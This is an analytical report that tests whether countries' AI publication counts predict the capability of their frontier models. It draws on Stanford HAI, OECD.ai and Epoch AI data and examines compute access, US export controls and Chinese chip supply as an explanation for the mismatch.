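# Do National Paper Counts Predict Frontier AI Capability?

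## What is being compared when papers are set against frontier models?

Analysts usually measure how much artificial intelligence (AI) research a country does by counting the AI publications that a bibliographic database credits to it. Most tables give this paper count as a share of the world total. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Of the two largest AI powers, China publishes more papers, but the United States builds more capable models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, China accounted for 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024 and the United States for 7.3%. In 2025 the United States produced 50 "notable" models to China's 30. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that every model at the very frontier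 from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States.

The size of this mismatch depends a good deal on how people count, on both sides.

### How a paper comes to count for a country

Two of the main sources of national paper counts, Stanford HAI and the OECD's policy observatory OECD.ai, both use OpenAlex, an open database of more than 245 million research publications, but they identify AI papers differently. Stanford HAI uses a program to match titles and abstracts against 15,000 computer science topics, first by exact wording and then by related meaning. OECD.ai relies on the subject tags in OpenAlex. According to its *OpenAlex Methodological note*, a paper on computer vision or speech recognition qualifies only if it also has a tag under "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", so the total is probably conservative.

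Stanford HAI's count of AI publications came to about 258,000 in 2024, all in English. Each journal article, conference paper or preprint (a paper that authors post online before formal review) counts as one. A minor application of a known technique therefore counts the same as a paper that introduces a new way of training models.

Papers are assigned to countries by their authors' institutions, not nationalities, so a Chinese citizen working at Stanford adds to the American count. When a paper has authors in several countries, full counting, which Stanford HAI uses, gives each country one credit, while fractional counting divides one credit equally among the authors. For a paper with two authors at American universities and one at a Chinese university, the United States and China each get 1 credit under full counting, but 2/3 and 1/3 under fractional counting. OECD.ai offers both methods.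 Full counting favors countries whose researchers are often a minority of the authors on international papers.

Missing country data probably distorts the shares more than either rule does. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of the AI papers in its 2024 count, and OECD.ai has affiliations for only about 51% of its papers. Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from the different ways the two sources treat papers with no known country. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses OECD.ai's fractional counts and puts China at 33.1% in 2024, nearly double Stanford HAI's figure for the same year. But its percentages exclude papers with no known country, while Stanford HAI includes them in the total. Excluding them from the Stanford data raises China's share to about 29% and the American share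 to 12%.

On either basis, China's share is well above the American share, at about 2.4 times as large in Stanford HAI's data for 2024 and three times as large in Hung's for 2025. Both ratios rely on the assumption, which neither source tests, that papers without an address are split among countries in roughly the same proportions as papers with one.

### How a model comes to count as notable

The totals of 50 and 30 come from a dataset that Epoch AI curates by hand. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

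- it was the best existing model for some task of genuine interest, usually as shown by a recognised benchmark (a standard set of test problems);
- its paper has more than 5,000 citations;
- it has more than a million monthly users;
- its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher;
- it has comparable historical significance.

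Epoch's staff can also add a model at their discretion. If a model has no published paper, an announcement or a news article can document it instead, so Epoch can still include models from secretive companies.

Notable is a much wider category than frontier. A weather-forecasting system can qualify as notable by beating other weather-forecasting systems. Of 3,731 models in one version of the dataset, 1,128 met a notability criterion and only 138 had Epoch AI's "frontier" label. Epoch AI assigns that label by training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. It limits the label to the top five models at the time of release on one page, and to the top ten on the overview page of its *Data on AI Models* (2025). Both definitions select the largest training runs, which can still produce mediocre models.

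Stanford HAI credits a notable model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it has an affiliation there. A model can therefore count for two countries, much as a paper can under full counting. Epoch's own records assign countries by developing organisation instead, and list Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. The choice of method hardly affects the comparison with China, but it could greatly change a smaller country's total. For 2025, Stanford HAI credits the United Kingdom with one notable model and Google with 12. If it had used Epoch's country labels, the British figure would presumably be several times higher.

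Because of the citation criterion, notable models and research output are not fully independent measures. Widely cited papers can put a country's models on the list directly. They also help indirectly, because Epoch AI searches highly cited publications for candidates and accepts 100 citations as one sign that a benchmark is recognised. (The threshold for models themselves is not entirely settled, as Epoch AI gives 1,000 citations on the dataset's main page.) If anything, this overlap should make the two measures agree more, so it cannot explain why they disagree. It probably matters little for the 2025 totals, since few papers collect 5,000 citations within a year.

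The cost criterion is more awkward because a model can count as notable simply for being expensive to train. A finding that countries with more computing power produce more notable models is therefore partly true by definition.

### Three scales for capability itself

A count of notable models also doesn't show how good the best one is. Researchers measure that with scales similar to chess ratings, where the zero point is arbitrary and only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful.

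The Arena score comes from a public website where people type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena's *FAQ* says the site uses a statistical method called Bradley-Terry to find the ratings that best account for all the votes. The method closely resembles the Elo system in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Votes cast after the models' names appear do not count, and a correction called style control adjusts for presentation, such as length and formatting. The score measures which answers people prefer, and those are not always the correct ones. The rules also change over time, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site began to include votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into contests. It then had to correct for two new biases, one towards the answer on the left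 and one towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks. No single benchmark works for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones get nearly everything right. Epoch's solution, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. As Epoch AI explains, the method estimates a capability C for every model, together with a difficulty D and a slope α for every benchmark, so that

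expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

fits the observed scores as well as possible. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level: going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML, a test of equal difficulty. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Those two models came out in June 2024 and August 2025, so 20 points represent something like fourteen months of progress at the frontier. Other models get a 90% credible interval, often several points wide, and a model needs at least four scores in the informative middle range to get a rating at all. Nothing about country, company or compute enters the calculation, which makes the ECI a fairer test of paper counts than the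 list of notable models. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the methods paper and supplied some of its co-authors, although Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product.

The third scale belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the standards agency NIST. CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro using a simpler form of the same theory. It has no slopes and works on individual tasks, so a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. Five domains get equal weight: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three, which would raise a 50% chance to 75%. In a later evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3, CAISI expressed the same conversion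 as ten times the odds for every 400 points. CAISI runs the tests itself, and some of the tasks are not public, so developers have less opportunity to train on them. But CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race, which is a reason to check its results against the other scales.

Points on one scale do not convert into points on another, but gaps on both can be measured in time. The capability lag is the time between the frontier reaching a given level and a country's best model reaching it. By the ECI, Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to the end of 2025.

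### Three meanings of "predict"

The word "predict" can carry at least three claims here, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

The simplest claim is that countries with more papers have better models now. To test it, one ranks countries by paper count and by the capability of their best model in the same year, then checks whether the rankings match. China and the United States are enough to refute a strict rule, but a general tendency could still hold across thirty countries with these two as exceptions.

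A second claim is that paper counts are a leading indicator of capability, meaning that growth in papers comes before growth in capability and helps to forecast it. A country could be behind today and still fit this pattern if its research grew first and its models are now catching up. But the claim needs a stated lead time, or at least a mechanism that suggests one. China's share of AI papers first passed the American share in 2005–06, long before anyone had built a large language model, so if the delay can be chosen afterwards, almost any later Chinese success will seem to confirm the claim.

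The third is the most demanding, and for a forecaster the most useful: papers add information once compute and money are known. Large, rich countries tend to have more of everything, so papers and good models might go together only because both follow from size. In symbols, let C be the capability of a country's best model, P its paper count and K the computing power available to its developers, and suppose that

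C = a + bP + cK.

The question is then whether b differs from zero. If b is zero, knowing a country's paper count doesn't help predict its capability once we know how many chips it has, even if paper counts and capability rise and fall together. We could add money to the equation in the same way as K. Papers can predict capability without causing it, so none of the three claims requires a causal link.

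Hung states the second claim clearly. He writes that scholarly articles "act as a leading indicator", revealing emerging research directions and national strengths and supplying the open knowledge on which later technology builds. The hypothesis is reasonable, but his study does not test it. He says the analysis measures shares of publications "but not technological or strategic capability", and his conclusion repeats the leading-indicator idea only conditionally, with an "if".

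The study includes a forecasting exercise, but it uses only paper shares and so does not test whether they predict capability. Hung applies the Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series improve the forecast of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. He asks, for example, whether the American share helps to forecast the Chinese share. Of the 12 pairings he tried among China, the United States, the European Union and India, two passed the usual 5% threshold, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A direct test of the hypothesis would replace one of the series with a measure of capability, but capability data cover a much shorter period. Hung had 26 years of paper shares, while Epoch's comparison of American and Chinese models on the ECI begins in 2023.

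## Do countries that publish more AI papers build better models?

The easiest claim to check is that countries with more papers have better models now. The table compares papers and citations for 2024, the latest year with publication data, with notable models for 2025. The figures come from Stanford HAI. The second column shows the paper shares recalculated to exclude papers with no known country.

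| | Papers, 2024 | Papers with a known country, 2024 | Citations, 2024 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 29.2% | 20.6% | 30 |
| Europe | 11.1% | 18.2% | 19.5% | 2 |
| India | 7.6% | 12.4% | – | none listed |
| United States | 7.3% | 12.0% | 12.6% | 50 |
| Rest of the world | 17.1% | 28.1% | – | 7 listed, 5 of them South Korean |
| Unknown | 39.3% | – | – | – |

The United States built the most notable models despite publishing slightly fewer papers than India. European papers attracted nearly as many citations as Chinese ones, but Europe built only two notable models, one French and one British.

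India's count of zero is uncertain because Stanford HAI's chart for 2025 covers only seven countries and territories, which account for 89 of the year's 95 models. An Indian model could be among the other six. But four of the seven places on the chart have only one model each, so India would presumably have appeared if it had two or more, and with one it would still rank below Europe. Indian developers were also at an early stage. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), these two models from the company SarvamAI were the largest that anyone in India had trained from scratch. SarvamAI's previous model was built on Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral AI.

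A rank correlation measures how well two orderings match. The usual version, Spearman's, takes the difference d between each country's two ranks and computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of countries. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated ones give something near 0. By papers the order is China, Europe, India, United States. By notable models it is United States, China, Europe, India. Three of them drop one place and the United States climbs three, so the squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12, and ρ = 1 − 72/60 = −0.2.

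Four cases can show very little. There are only 24 ways to order them, and 15 of those would give a ρ of −0.2 or higher. Even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24. The negative sign depends on India's lead over the United States in papers, about a quarter of a percentage point. If those two countries swapped places, ρ would be +0.4.

The United States and India swap places in the OECD.ai data that Hung uses, where the United States had 12.0% of papers in 2025 and India had 9.8%. China's share was 35.9%, about twice Stanford HAI's figure, mainly because the OECD.ai data leave out papers with no known country. The 2025 data are still provisional.

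Hung's tables also allow a wider test, because they cover eleven countries individually. A zero in the last column means the country does not appear on Stanford HAI's chart.

| Country | Share of AI papers, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 35.9% | 30 |
| United States | 12.0% | 50 |
| India | 9.8% | 0 |
| Japan | 3.1% | 0 |
| South Korea | 3.0% | 5 |
| Germany | 2.8% | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 2.7% | 1 |
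| Canada | 1.7% | 1 |
| France | 1.7% | 1 |
| Spain | 1.0% | 0 |
| Singapore | 0.9% | 0 |

The rank correlation is 0.47 when tied countries share the average of their ranks. A positive correlation fits the claim, but with eleven countries it would have to reach about 0.62 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The correlation also comes entirely from China and the United States, which hold the top two places in both columns. Among the other nine countries, the correlation is exactly zero. For example, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom have paper shares within half a percentage point of one another, but South Korea has five notable models (four of them from LG), the United Kingdom has one, and Japan and Germany have none. Crediting the United Kingdom with Google DeepMind's models would move it to third place and leave both correlations almost unchanged.

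So the data fit a weak version of the claim, that countries with very large research systems also tend to build many models. Nothing in the data suggests that a country with 3% of the world's papers will do better than one with 1%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures quality more directly than a count of notable models, but most of the models it rates are American or Chinese, so it can't support a ranking of eleven countries. It does allow a comparison between France and China, which has more than twenty times as many papers. In Epoch AI's data, the French model Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scores about 135, between four and five points below the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025.

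### Two misleading figures in the press

A stronger test would be whether a country's models improve after its research grows. That requires figures from several years, and taking them from successive editions of the AI Index can easily lead to errors. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), an article on the 2026 edition, reports that China has 23.2% of the world's AI publications and that its number of notable models "doubled from 15" to 30 in a year.

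The 23.2% figure is for 2023 and comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The 2026 chapter puts China at 17.8% for 2024. The Next Web seems to have combined the two editions, since its 69.7% share for Chinese patents also matches the 2025 edition, while its 20.6% share for Chinese citations matches the 2026 one.

China's share of research appeared to fall by nearly a quarter in one year because the share of papers with no known country rose from 20.7% to 39.3%. Stanford HAI thinks this rise probably reflects changes in the coverage of the underlying records. Among papers with a known country, China's share was 29.2% in both years, and the American share rose slightly, from 11.6% to 12.0%.

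The doubling of Chinese models is a different kind of error. The 15 comes from a copy of Epoch AI's database that Stanford HAI took in March 2025, and the 30 from a copy taken in February 2026. Between the two copies, Epoch AI kept adding models from 2024, and the worldwide total for that year rose from 61 to 98. According to *Inclusion*, Epoch AI's guide to what enters the database, it usually adds the most prominent models within days of release but can take months to add less prominent ones.

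Stanford HAI reports that, in the revised data, releases fell in every major geographic area in 2025. The revised 2024 totals must therefore be higher than 30 for China and higher than 50 for the United States. China's original 2024 total was only 15, so its releases had appeared to double in 2025.

Even the decline may disappear as entries are added to the database. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition also reported a fall in every major area, with the worldwide total dropping 42%, from 105 in 2023 to 61 in 2024. Later additions raised those totals to 119 and 98, which reduced the drop to 18%. A handful of late entries would erase the latest fall, from 98 to 95. The most recent year in this database will usually look worse than it was, because some of its entries are added later.

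The figures within the 2026 edition also differ. The chapter counts 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, but Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web page that summarises the chapter, gives 59 and 35 without explaining the difference. The ratio of American to Chinese models is about 1.7 in both.

Together, the two errors could lead a reader who compared the editions to infer that research and models move in opposite directions. China's paper share would appear to drop by a quarter while its number of models doubled, but neither change took place.

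### Allowing for a delay

Papers may matter only after some years, as students become senior researchers and ideas turn into products. A country's paper count would then be a leading indicator, and a natural way to begin testing this is to look at when China overtook the United States in paper count.

Hung dates the crossing to 2005–06. Cady and Etzioni, in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, a 2019 analysis for the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used a different database and a different way of assigning papers to countries and arrived at 2006, so the date seems fairly reliable. They attribute the crossing to a surge in Chinese publishing that began around 2001 and peaked in 2010.

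If a lead in AI papers led to better models after a fixed delay, the United States' lead in frontier models in 2025 would reflect an earlier lead in papers. Apart from a near tie around 2016–17, the United States last led in papers in 2005 or earlier, so the delay would have to be at least twenty years.

A twenty-year delay is hard to accept as a prediction. Nobody appears to have proposed it in advance, and the main reason to choose it is that shorter delays fail. Research from 2005 was also far removed from today's models, since the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, dates from 2017. The researchers who wrote those early papers may have contributed indirectly by training the people who later built the models, but then the useful indicator would be the number of people trained.

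A twenty-year delay also implies that China should overtake the United States at the frontier in about 2025 or 2026, which had not happened by the end of Epoch AI's data in December 2025. After China's paper share first passed the United States', it fell in Hung's series from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015, below the European Union's, before climbing again. With a fixed twenty-year delay, Chinese models would therefore pull far ahead by 2030 and then lose nearly all of that lead by 2035, a pattern that no plausible mechanism would produce.

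The next table shows results for other delays between papers and models. The third column gives the ratio of China's papers to America's in each year of Hung's data. The last column gives the rank correlation, across the same eleven countries, between papers in that year and notable models in 2025.

| Year of papers | Delay to 2025 | Chinese papers per American paper | Rank correlation with notable models in 2025 |
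|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 25 years | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 2005 | 20 years | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 2010 | 15 years | 1.9 | 0.34 |
| 2015 | 10 years | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| 2020 | 5 years | 1.1 | 0.41 |
| 2025 | none | 3.0 | 0.47 |

If we can choose any delay between papers and models, we can use the third column to "predict" almost anything about 2025. From the papers of 2000 we would predict American dominance, from those of 2005 a modest American lead, from those of 2010 a large Chinese lead, and from those of 2015 or 2020 near equality. The actual ratio of Chinese to American notable models, 0.6, lies between the values for 2000 and 2005, but that is a coincidence anyone could find by trying different delays.

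The correlations are a better test because they use all eleven countries. If papers led models by a fixed period, the correlation should be clearly stronger at that lag than at others. Instead, it varies between 0.26 and 0.52 and never reaches 0.62. It is highest for 2005 mainly because India, which has no listed model, published little then.

India also fits worst with the expectation that research growth leads to models. Its share of the world's AI papers rose almost ninefold between 2000 and 2025, from 1.1% to 9.8%, while China's rose about sevenfold, from 4.9% to 35.9%. Yet China had 30 notable models in 2025 and India apparently had none. South Korea, the only other country of the eleven whose share grew, fits the expectation better, with five. The American share fell by more than half over the same period, from 27.6% to 12.0%, but American companies built every frontier model from 2023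 on.

Hung's Granger tests can't show whether countries that publish more papers build better AI models, because they only test whether one paper share predicts another. Before correction, he found two links, one from past American shares to the Chinese share and one from past European Union shares to the American share. Paper shares must add up to 100%, so when one rises, the combined share of the others must fall. Hung points out that this alone can make one share seem to predict another.

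Running the same test on papers and capability is not yet practical. Even the simplest version has to estimate three numbers (a constant, the effect of last year's capability and the effect of last year's papers), but the three annual capability scores, for 2023 to 2025, yield only two usable observations. Stanford HAI's national counts of notable models offer a longer series, going back to 2003, but the early data is thin. Epoch AI calls its coverage before 2010 "quite sparse", and it lists 215 models from before that year and more than 3,300 after it.

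### Counting only the most-cited papers

Most AI papers have no influence on frontier models, so counting only the important ones might predict capability better. Stanford HAI's figures partly support this, since the more selective counts come closer to the ratio of notable models. In 2024, China had 2.4 times as many AI papers as the United States, 1.6 times as many citations, and 0.9 times as many of the year's 100 most-cited papers. In 2025, it had 0.6 times as many notable models.

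The United States ranks first on only one of these research measures, the list of the 100 most-cited papers. Some papers appear in both rows because of full counting.

| Papers among the year's 100 most cited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

Part of this success is circular. Stanford HAI noted in its 2025 edition that the most-cited papers of 2023 included OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, Meta's on Llama 2 and Google's on PaLM-E. These reports describe models that the companies had already built, and researchers cite them because the models matter. A list with such reports near the top is bound to favour the country that builds the leading models. The citations to these reports result from the models, so they can't serve as a leading indicator.

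The trend in paper counts is weaker evidence about capability than the order of the countries. The American lead fell from 31 papers to 5 in three years, and a straight line through the four points would put China in front in 2025. A capability forecast based on the list would have had the American lead almost gone by 2024. But Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI, and none reached the frontier.

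The list does not clearly improve the wider ranking either. Stanford HAI's chart gives 2024 figures for ten places, in this order: the United States, China, Hong Kong, Australia, the United Kingdom, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and India. The rank correlation between these figures and the number of notable models from each place in 2025 is 0.66, just high enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level. But the chart leaves out South Korea, which was third in the world for notable models. If South Korea is added in last place for papers, as its absence suggests, the correlation falls to 0.40. Australia also fits poorly, with 14 of the most-cited papers and no listed model.

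Citations also take time to accumulate, which is a practical problem for forecasters. The list for 2024 appeared in 2026, and Stanford HAI warns that its contents can still change. Revisions to older years have been small (the American total for 2022 went from 59 to 58), but forecasters need the newest year, which is the least settled.

A looser citation measure gives the opposite result, making the mismatch between countries' shares of papers and their models worse. Hung uses OECD.ai's category of high-impact papers, roughly the top quarter by citations per year since publication. In 2025 China had about 48% of these papers among the countries and blocs he compares, against about 38% of all papers. The United States had 13% to 14% of the high-impact papers and 15% to 16% of the total.

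The two sources conflict on whose papers get more citations on average. In Stanford HAI's data, dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers suggests that the average American paper gets about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. In Hung's data, Chinese papers averaged about 38 citations in 2025 and American papers about 15. Both sets of figures start from OpenAlex, and the reason for the conflict is unclear. Hung's averages look strange, because 38 citations would be a remarkable average for papers less than a year old, if that is what the figure describes. Until someone resolves this, the case for citation counts rests mainly on the most-cited papers, which are few and include some announcements of models.

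### A forecast from 2019

All of these comparisons were made after the fact, and with several countries, years and measures to choose from, it's possible to find some combination in which paper counts match model quality. A forecast is harder to adjust to fit the results. In 2019, Cady and Etzioni made one about AI research, but the press reported it as a forecast about AI as a whole.

Cady and Etzioni ranked more than two million AI papers published up to the end of 2018 by citations, year by year, and counted how many in the top half, the top 10% and the top 1% came from each country. In 2018 the United States had 29% of the papers in the top 10%, down from 47% in 1982, and China had 26.5%. They fitted a straight line to the previous five years and projected that China would pass the United States in the top half of papers in 2019, in the top 10% in 2020 and in the top 1% in 2025.

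Cady and Etzioni used a rough method to assign institutions to countries. They counted an institution as American if its web address ended in .com or .edu, and as Chinese if the address ended in .cn or .hk or if its name included "China", "Chinese" or a listed place such as Beijing or Nanjing. A Chinese company with a .com address, such as Alibaba, could therefore count as American. They thought the effect was limited, since fewer than 2% of the Chinese papers had any .com affiliation.

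The forecast about papers has held up well, although no later source repeats the exact measure. Stanford HAI found that China became the leading source of AI citations in the late 2010s, ahead of Europe and the United States. China's large lead in the high-impact papers Hung identified also fits the forecasts for the top half and the top 10%.

The forecast for the top 1% is harder to check because Stanford HAI's 2024 list has only 100 papers, the top 0.04%, while the top 1% would have been about 2,600. The United States still led on that list by 46 to 41. But Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers, and Cady and Etzioni counted it as part of China. If at least six of those papers had no author on the mainland, China was already ahead by their 2019 definition. Since China generally does better in broader groups of papers, it has probably passed the United States in the top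 1% too, at about the time forecast.

The press coverage went further than the study. AI Business' *China To Overtake U.S. In AI Within 5 Years* (2019) presented the same analysis as evidence that China could become the world leader in AI within five years, well ahead of its government's 2030 target. The study's title referred only to AI research, and even there Cady and Etzioni found the United States "firmly ahead" on one measure, the best-paper awards that conference committees give to a handful of papers.

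Five years from that article was March 2024. By then China had long since passed the United States in total citations, but all the frontier models were American, and they remained so through the end of 2025. The trend in papers continued roughly as expected, but China did not lead in models by the deadline. A single forecast is weak evidence, though, and this one might have done better with a later deadline.

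## How much of the mismatch does access to compute explain?

The usual explanation for the mismatch is that frontier models, unlike papers, require enormous computing power (compute). Models generally become more capable when developers train them with more compute, because they can have more parameters and learn from more data. Developers also need compute to test ideas on smaller models before an expensive training run. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other development work rather than to the final training runs of the models it released.

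A paper needs far less compute than a frontier model. A university group with eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can do about 1.7 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP) in a month, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of the chips' rated speed. That is enough for many publishable experiments, but it is about one thirty-thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4. A country with many researchers and few chips could therefore lead the world in papers and still trail in frontier models.

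If access to compute explains the mismatch, then c, the effect of compute in the equation C = a + bP + cK, is large. The effect of papers, b, could still be positive, since good research could help a country get more out of its chips.

### Computing power by country

Estimates put US compute at about 5 to 14 times China's, depending partly on whether they count chips by location or by owner. Chips differ in speed, so analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this using each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations.

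*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, puts 75% of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This estimate relies on customs records and includes the chips that China makes itself. Customs records are useful because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate. The report adds that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the chips by number. The average chip in China must therefore be about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

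Counting compute by owner widens the gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of 500 AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 |
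| Chips that ended up in each country since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 |
| Chips that companies owned at the end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 14 |

The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips and assigns rented chips to the cloud provider. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both in China's total, which it estimates at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world's compute. This figure is the most relevant one for explaining Chinese models, because a developer can train on any chip it can access, wherever the chip is and whoever owns it.

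The location figures also don't entirely fit the compute explanation. If 72% of compute went to the United States and 10% to China, the other 18% went to countries that together produced about 15 notable models in 2025, half as many as China. Some of those chips belong to American cloud companies with data centres abroad, and Chinese developers rent others, so it's hard to tell how much compute was available to local developers. But having chips in a country is clearly not enough to produce notable models there.

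### Export controls and the ways around them

The gap is partly deliberate, because the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions are meant to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier models, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

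Nvidia responded to the first controls with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek used H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1. BIS stopped H800 sales to China in October 2023. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the same round of rules extended the controls on chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries and blacklisted two Chinese developers of advanced chips, along with their subsidiaries. Nvidia then sold China a much weaker chip, the H20.

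Policy has gone back and forth since then. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a series of new restrictions that began in the last weeks of the Biden administration and continued under President Trump. One of them, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped those sales. It allowed them again that summer, and in December it said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a considerably better chip. Epoch AI reported that by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the H200.

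Large H200 sales would substantially increase China's computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article arguing for strict controls, calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so three million would roughly double ChinaTalk's total for the country.

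Smuggling has been a substantial source of chips too. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Most of the evidence comes from indictments and journalism, but some comes from trade statistics. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

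Until recently, Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that American rules generally permitted this. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting round the chip controls in this way. Since 19 November, it has required a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that were already providing it have 90 days to get a licence.

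The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations. That is about 760 H100s. A site of that size, running at 40% of its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would need almost three months to train a model like Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, based on Epoch AI's estimate of that model's training compute. It would need about 26 years to train one like Grok 4.

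China's own chips can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. The estimate is that low because Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and to get 9 times as much compute out of each gigabyte, which gives it roughly 100 times as much compute overall. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents. By comparison, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

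Rated speed probably also overstates how well Chinese chips perform in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* describes the chips' software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Training on Chinese chips is possible, though it costs more. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

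### What Chinese developers have said about chips

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI could put enormous amounts into research on its next generation of models. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that other Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations at around the same time. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* describes a leaked transcript of later remarks by Liang as covering Huawei's systems and DeepSeek's own compute in unusual technical detail.

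These people have reasons to blame chips, since they can use a shortage to excuse a second-place model and to argue for subsidies at home or looser controls abroad. Lin's remark is more informative than a general complaint because it identifies which use of compute suffers. If serving customers takes up most of the chips, developers have only the remainder for the experiments they use to find better methods.

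Announcements of delays are somewhat better evidence, since companies usually dislike making them. In November 2026, Tencent said its next model would be late and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to increase from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That is roughly what one would expect if Moonshot rented half its compute abroad and otherwise worked the same way.

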